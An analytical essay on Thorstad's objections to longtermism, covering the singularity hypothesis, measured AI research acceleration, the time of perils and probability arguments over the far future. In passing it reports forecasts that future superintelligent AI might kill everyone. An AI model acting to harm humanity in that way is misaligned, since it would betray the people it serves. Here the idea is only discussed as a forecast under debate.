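Thorstad addressed the second question in "Against the singularity hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves, and the improved systems will do so ever faster, until AI is far more intelligent than people. Thorstad chose it because the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers had defended it in serious academic work. He says that their arguments and similar ones often assume that research will keep yielding constant or even increasing returns, which is not how most social scientists see research.

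The acceleration is essential. If AI's ability doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times greater after ten years. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, there would be no limit to the number of doublings within two years. In October 2025 Thorstad told Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that some people now defend a "weak" version without acceleration, which he considers a different claim. He acknowledged that others have built models that support the original hypothesis. He was scathing about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, whose arguments he thought failed on a close reading.

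A year later, the theory can be compared with measurements. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal data from the AI company Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

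The singularity hypothesis describes this mechanism, which has now had a large effect at one company. Anyone who thought diminishing returns would cancel out AI's help with research has to explain that effect. But a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the acceleration will continue, since it could be the start of a runaway process or a one-off gain. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. The next month, however, the lab's chief said that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

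So this part of the AI case has become more scrutable, at least to METR. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders are again asked to trust conclusions without seeing the best evidence for them, though this time an independent body has examined that evidence, as Thorstad wanted for pandemics.

Motives are harder to measure than speed. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models low-risk but put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Those views are consistent, because the danger Hubinger fears comes from later, more capable systems. Reassuring tests of today's models therefore do little to lower the forecast, since researchers still have to argue about whether later models will behave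 the same way.

### Who has been right so far

When evidence is this indirect, it is natural to ask whether the forecasters have done well before. Pierson and Gibert suggested to Thorstad that effective altruists had a good record, since they warned about pandemics before COVID-19 and worried about AI long before most people did.

Thorstad agreed that concern about both was warranted, and elsewhere in the interview he praised effective altruists as one of the few groups to raise the alarm about pandemics. But he said the hosts were counting the wrong predictions. Effective altruists had warned of existential catastrophes caused by pandemics and by AI, and neither kind has happened.

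He also brought up nanotechnology, which the hosts had already mentioned as a possible miss. Around the turn of the century, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in rationalist circles, a community that overlaps with effective altruism, feared that tiny self-replicating machines would destroy humanity. According to Thorstad, Yudkowsky thought the only way to prevent this was to build a superintelligent AI first, and founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, to build one. Yudkowsky later decided that superintelligent AI would itself kill everyone.

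The nanotechnology story fairly counts against Yudkowsky's judgement. It is weaker evidence about effective altruists in general, since the movement only took its name in 2011 and many of its members never shared that fear. Thorstad scores the other warnings too harshly. Ord's estimates cover a hundred years, so the absence of an existential catastrophe in the first few is almost no evidence for or against them, and if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it as correct. COVID-19 and the rapid progress of AI are good evidence that effective altruists noticed important dangers early, but much weaker evidence that those dangers could end humanity.

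## Answering a challenge with "it still has some probability"

Carlsmith answered doubts about AI risk by arguing for each premise. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post of 26 December 2025, Thorstad makes a separate complaint about the nontrivial probability gambit, in which people answer a challenge by saying only that the claim still has some probability, without offering a new argument. People can use the gambit to defend any claim longtermists need, including claims about AI, but Thorstad and his critics argue mostly about the time of perils hypothesis.

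### Why longtermists need the time of perils

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. Thorstad explained to Pierson and Gibert why longtermists who think the risk is high need something like it. At 34, he would accept a gruelling cancer treatment with a 50% chance of success, because he could look forward to a long life afterwards. At 95, he might choose a hospice, since something else would probably kill him soon. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it is more like the older patient, because surviving one threat would still leave it exposed to the next.

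Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and all centuries are equally valuable. Humanity can then expect four more centuries (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4). Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, and the gain of one century would be the same at any other constant level of risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

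Now suppose the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and then falls to 0.002%, ten thousand times lower. If humanity survives those three centuries, it can expect to last about 50,000 more. Removing this century's risk raises humanity's chance of surviving them from 51% to 64%, which adds about 6,400 centuries to its expected future.

Thorstad finds such a large and lasting fall in risk hard to believe. It would also have to come soon, because at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving 27 centuries is about 1 in 400. Longtermists usually blame today's high risk on powerful technology, which will presumably become more powerful. One common answer is that advanced AI will protect humanity, but the longest written defence Thorstad could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs.

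### One per cent of a huge number

Thorstad claims that the time of perils and similar hypotheses are implausible to begin with (he calls this Antecedent Implausibility), and that nobody has given enough evidence to change that (Insufficient Evidence). A defender who uses the gambit doesn't directly dispute either claim, but says that even a small probability is enough when so much is at stake.

Thorstad's first example is the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whose *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) argues that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. A critic who disagrees, he says, must show that the scenario most favourable to longtermism is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". The earlier time-of-perils example supports him. If the time of perils hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, removing this century's risk is worth about 65 centuries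 in expectation, and 64 of them come from that 1%. The hypothesis contributes less than the alternative only if its probability is below about 1 in 6,400.

Thorstad's other example is a blog post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025). The blogger supposed a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, which makes 10⁴⁸ people in expectation. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would then add 10²⁸ expected lives. The blogger argued that Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils might make this result a hundred times smaller, which would hardly matter, and added that the future might hold vastly more minds: "I wouldn't bet on such a scenario, but it's not impossible."

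Thorstad quotes both posts accurately, but he describes Chappell's unfairly when he says that it mainly assigns probabilities without new evidence. Chappell was mostly discussing essays by other philosophers and warning readers not to pick the most likely model of the future and ignore the rest. In a footnote, he also allows that people may give a claim a vanishingly low probability if they sincerely think it deserves one. The criticism applies better to Bentham's Bulldog, whose post gives little support for its probabilities.

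In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell objected that calling the hypothesis "probably false" is compatible with a 1% or even a 40% chance that it is true.

Thorstad replied that academic readers already know how uncertainty works. He leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because he hasn't given adequate grounds for them, and readers would rightly object if he ended a paper by giving a figure like 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He calls arguments "inconclusive" so that readers can decide for themselves how badly they fail. One referee wanted him to make a stronger claim against longtermism than his draft did.

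This explains why Thorstad doesn't state a probability, but not why he doesn't say how low it would have to be for the argument to fail. David Mathers, a commenter who otherwise had some sympathy with Thorstad, pointed out the difference. An author can say that an argument fails only if some claim is extremely improbable, and still let readers judge how probable the claim is.

### Christmas carols and other futures

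Pascal's Wager says that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A familiar objection is that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad thinks anyone can make similar arguments about the far future. In his "time of carols", somebody ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to endless Christmas carols. People should respond that this is absurdly improbable, rather than invent an equally unlikely future full of Christmas cheer. But then they must also discuss how probable the time of perils is.

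Chappell replied that he had made an exception for opposite stakes that cancel out, and that the time of carols was not remotely as credible as the time of perils. Mathers argued that the time of carols is much more specific, and that people generally want to survive, so they may keep trying to make the world safer, whereas few will ever want endless carols. These are good reasons to think the time of perils is more likely, and the kind of argument Thorstad was asking for, but they don't show whether its probability is 1% or one in a billion.

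Another commenter, TFD, pointed out that one large positive term doesn't guarantee that an expected value is positive, because many smaller negative terms could offset it. Chappell accepted that other considerations could outweigh the 1% chance. One serious example is a cruel dictatorship that lasts for a very long time.

Thorstad also argues that tiny probabilities are normal for specific claims about the future. At most a hundred mutually exclusive futures can each have a 1% chance, but people can describe countless more. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he complained that effective altruists stress how many future people there could be, but not that probabilities can be as small as 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis claims that risk is high now, will fall quickly, will fall very far, and will stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad sees no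 obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

This is right about detailed futures, but a broad description covers many of them. "Humanity eventually becomes very safe" could be fairly likely even if each particular way of becoming safe is unlikely.

A commenter on Chappell's post, tobycrisford, noticed that both sides assign tiny probabilities. Giving the time of perils a probability of 10⁻²⁰ sounds overconfident, but someone who gives it 10% has to believe that the risk in a distant century will be minute if humanity gets that far, which sounds overconfident too. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because the risk need only shrink in inverse proportion to time. If the risk in century *N* is 1/*N*, starting with the second century, the expected length of the future is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

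The withdrawal may have been too generous, since this sum grows extremely slowly, reaching only about 17 centuries after a billion years. The expected future is enormous on a realistic timescale only if the risk falls faster than assumed here or the population keeps growing.

### How many zeros can longtermists lose?

Thorstad told Haimes that he distrusts attempts to refute longtermism by finding one fatal flaw. His planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, combines many modest objections, each of which removes some orders of magnitude from the supposed value of longtermist projects. He calls this "shedding zeroes". Each time a longtermist answers an objection by saying that the challenged claim still has a 1% chance of being true, that value loses two zeros. If five independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion.

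Whether that is ruinous depends on how many future lives are at stake. Thorstad quotes Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At $5,000 per life, a figure he mentioned to Haimes, the same money could save 200,000 people now. The table shows how many future lives the AI spending would save in expectation, for different sizes of future population.

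| Future people at stake | No further doubts | Five claims at 1% each | Ten claims at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵² | 10⁴⁷ | 10³⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 0.00001 |

With 10³⁰ future people, spending on AI risk still easily beats saving lives now after five such claims, but loses after ten. With 10⁵² future people, it wins in both cases. Thorstad allows that the longtermist case might still hold after one use of this reply, depending on the numbers, but thinks it unlikely to hold after a dozen.

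Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if longtermists need all the claims to be true and the claims are independent. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that even a civilisation lasting 10,000 years could produce enormous value, for example by creating happy digital minds. In that case, longtermists may not need both a very long future and a very large population. If any one of five independent claims were enough, the chance that at least one is true would be about 4.9%.

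The truth of one claim may also make others more likely. Very capable AI, for example, might both end the time of perils and make digital minds possible. If the first of five claims has a 1% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 1,600. Critics must also avoid counting the same doubt twice, since Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 presumably already reflects some doubt about whether AI is dangerous.

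### Fanaticism and other duties

Expected value can favour a tiny chance of a huge benefit over a smaller benefit that is guaranteed. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defines fanaticism as the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a good enough outcome beats any guaranteed good. People who reject this view sometimes propose ignoring probabilities below a threshold. Thorstad mentions thresholds of around 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton.

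Greaves and MacAskill reply that longtermist projects needn't involve such tiny chances. Wearing a seat belt to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of dying isn't fanatical, and they think society can affect the far future with a much higher probability than that. But if longtermists start from a probability of 1 in 100,000 and then rely on five more claims, each with a probability of 1%, the result is 10⁻¹⁵, which is just above Monton's threshold, and a sixth such claim would take it below.

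Bentham's Bulldog argues that people who are unsure whether fanaticism is right "should mostly behave as a fanatic". Thorstad points out that this repeats the gambit from three days earlier. But Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe drawbacks, such as making the right ranking of our options depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can now affect. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he doesn't have a non-fanatical theory he likes.

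Duties to other people cause a similar difficulty. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high and no serious moral constraint stands in the way, people ought to choose one of the best options. Thorstad replies that this argument works only if longtermist projects are much better than the alternatives. If they had to be a thousand times better, for example, estimates of their value could lose three fewer zeros before the argument failed.

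### Extraordinary claims

In *Epistemics (Part 6)*, Thorstad (2023) defended Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He wrote that it isn't enough to show that a claim is physically possible or that current evidence doesn't rule it out. One of his examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who gave substantial weight to the idea that some UFO sightings involve amazing devices or organisms from secret groups on Earth or beyond it. Hanson dismissed the usual explanation, that the witnesses were mistaken, in a few lines. Another example is Yudkowsky's claim that bad monetary policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars. That figure seemed excessive even to the economics blogger Yudkowsky had relied on.

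The maxim follows from how evidence changes probabilities. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the claim's odds by 100. This raises a 1% probability to about 50%, but a one-in-a-million probability only to about 1 in 10,000. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the claim's prior probability.

Thorstad accepts this. He told Pierson and Gibert, "By extraordinary, I just mean implausible," and said that if people ask why a claim is implausible, "we're mostly back to priors". For UFOs, the long history of mistaken reports of ghosts and witches helps set the prior. There is no similar record of whether technological civilisations become permanently safe.

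Pierson noted that someone in 1750 who predicted Moon landings and the end of smallpox would also have sounded extravagant. Thorstad agreed that some implausible predictions come true, but doubted that people can tell in advance which ones will.

### Whose priors count?

Chappell's most important reply was that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible. He thinks the researcher Carl Shulman has made a reasonably plausible case that humanity will be safe if it survives the next few centuries. He finds it extreme to rule out settling other star systems within two thousand years, as he takes Thorstad to do. Chappell wrote that a critic who treats his own priors as the default and requires everyone else to argue their way out of them is "just stacking the deck." Thorstad's only comment in the thread was posted about two hours earlier and dealt with his academic papers.

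Chappell also thinks near-zero estimates ignore the chance that the model behind them is wrong. Suppose a model gives the time of perils a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is mistaken, in which case the right figure would be 1%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000. Thorstad told Haimes that AI sceptics have also made ungrounded forecasts, saying that AI would never do something it did six months later, which is a reason to take such errors seriously. But the calculation depends on the 1%, which is itself a prior, and assuming 1% for the time of carols would give the same result.

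Finally, Chappell is too quick to conclude that people who refuse to put a number on a possibility effectively give it zero weight. Thorstad described to Pierson and Gibert how governments and oil companies plan for the distant future by considering several scenarios without giving each a precise probability. A planner who chooses a policy that works tolerably well in all of them hasn't ignored any. Still, a donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety has to decide how much the far future should count, and Thorstad didn't explain how to use these methods to decide that.

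In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell argues that people can form reasonable expectations about the long-run effects of their actions. He says they needn't prove their beliefs to a sceptic, because all beliefs eventually depend on "contestable judgment calls". A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who judges, just as confidently, that starting a nuclear war would be good. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle such a disagreement, so people have to examine the actual claims.

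If Chappell may keep his priors without convincing a sceptic, Thorstad may also judge the time of perils extremely unlikely without convincing longtermists. A commenter called David T noted that Chappell had dismissed the time of carols without stating a probability or giving an argument, and might well object if someone gave it "just 1%".

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that "all of the disagreement is about priors". He and effective altruists usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence for the time of perils. He then calls the idea crazy while they call it plausible, and neither side has any more reasons to give.

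It is easier to say who has the burden of proof when someone asks for money. Chappell says that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument. By that standard, longtermists who want donors to stop buying bed nets have to offer one to donors who don't share their priors. Thorstad also has to offer one if he wants longtermists to change their priors.

### Are these replies unfalsifiable?

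Nobody alive today could check either the claim that existential risk will stay low for a million years or its denial. A fairer test is whether any argument could defeat the reply. Chappell says a critic could defeat his by showing that the favourable scenarios are vanishingly unlikely, or that equally large stakes on the other side cancel them out. His reply is therefore not "unfalsifiable", even if the two sides can't agree on when a critic has succeeded. Bentham's Bulldog's finite calculations could also fail if enough of the claims behind them were both necessary and improbable.

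But Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that if there is any chance above zero of creating infinitely many happy minds, the expected number is infinite. Losing any finite number of zeros then makes no difference. No realistic evidence could reduce the probability to exactly zero, so it is fair to call this version "unfalsifiable". It also doesn't help much in deciding what to do, because buying bed nets might have some tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy minds too.
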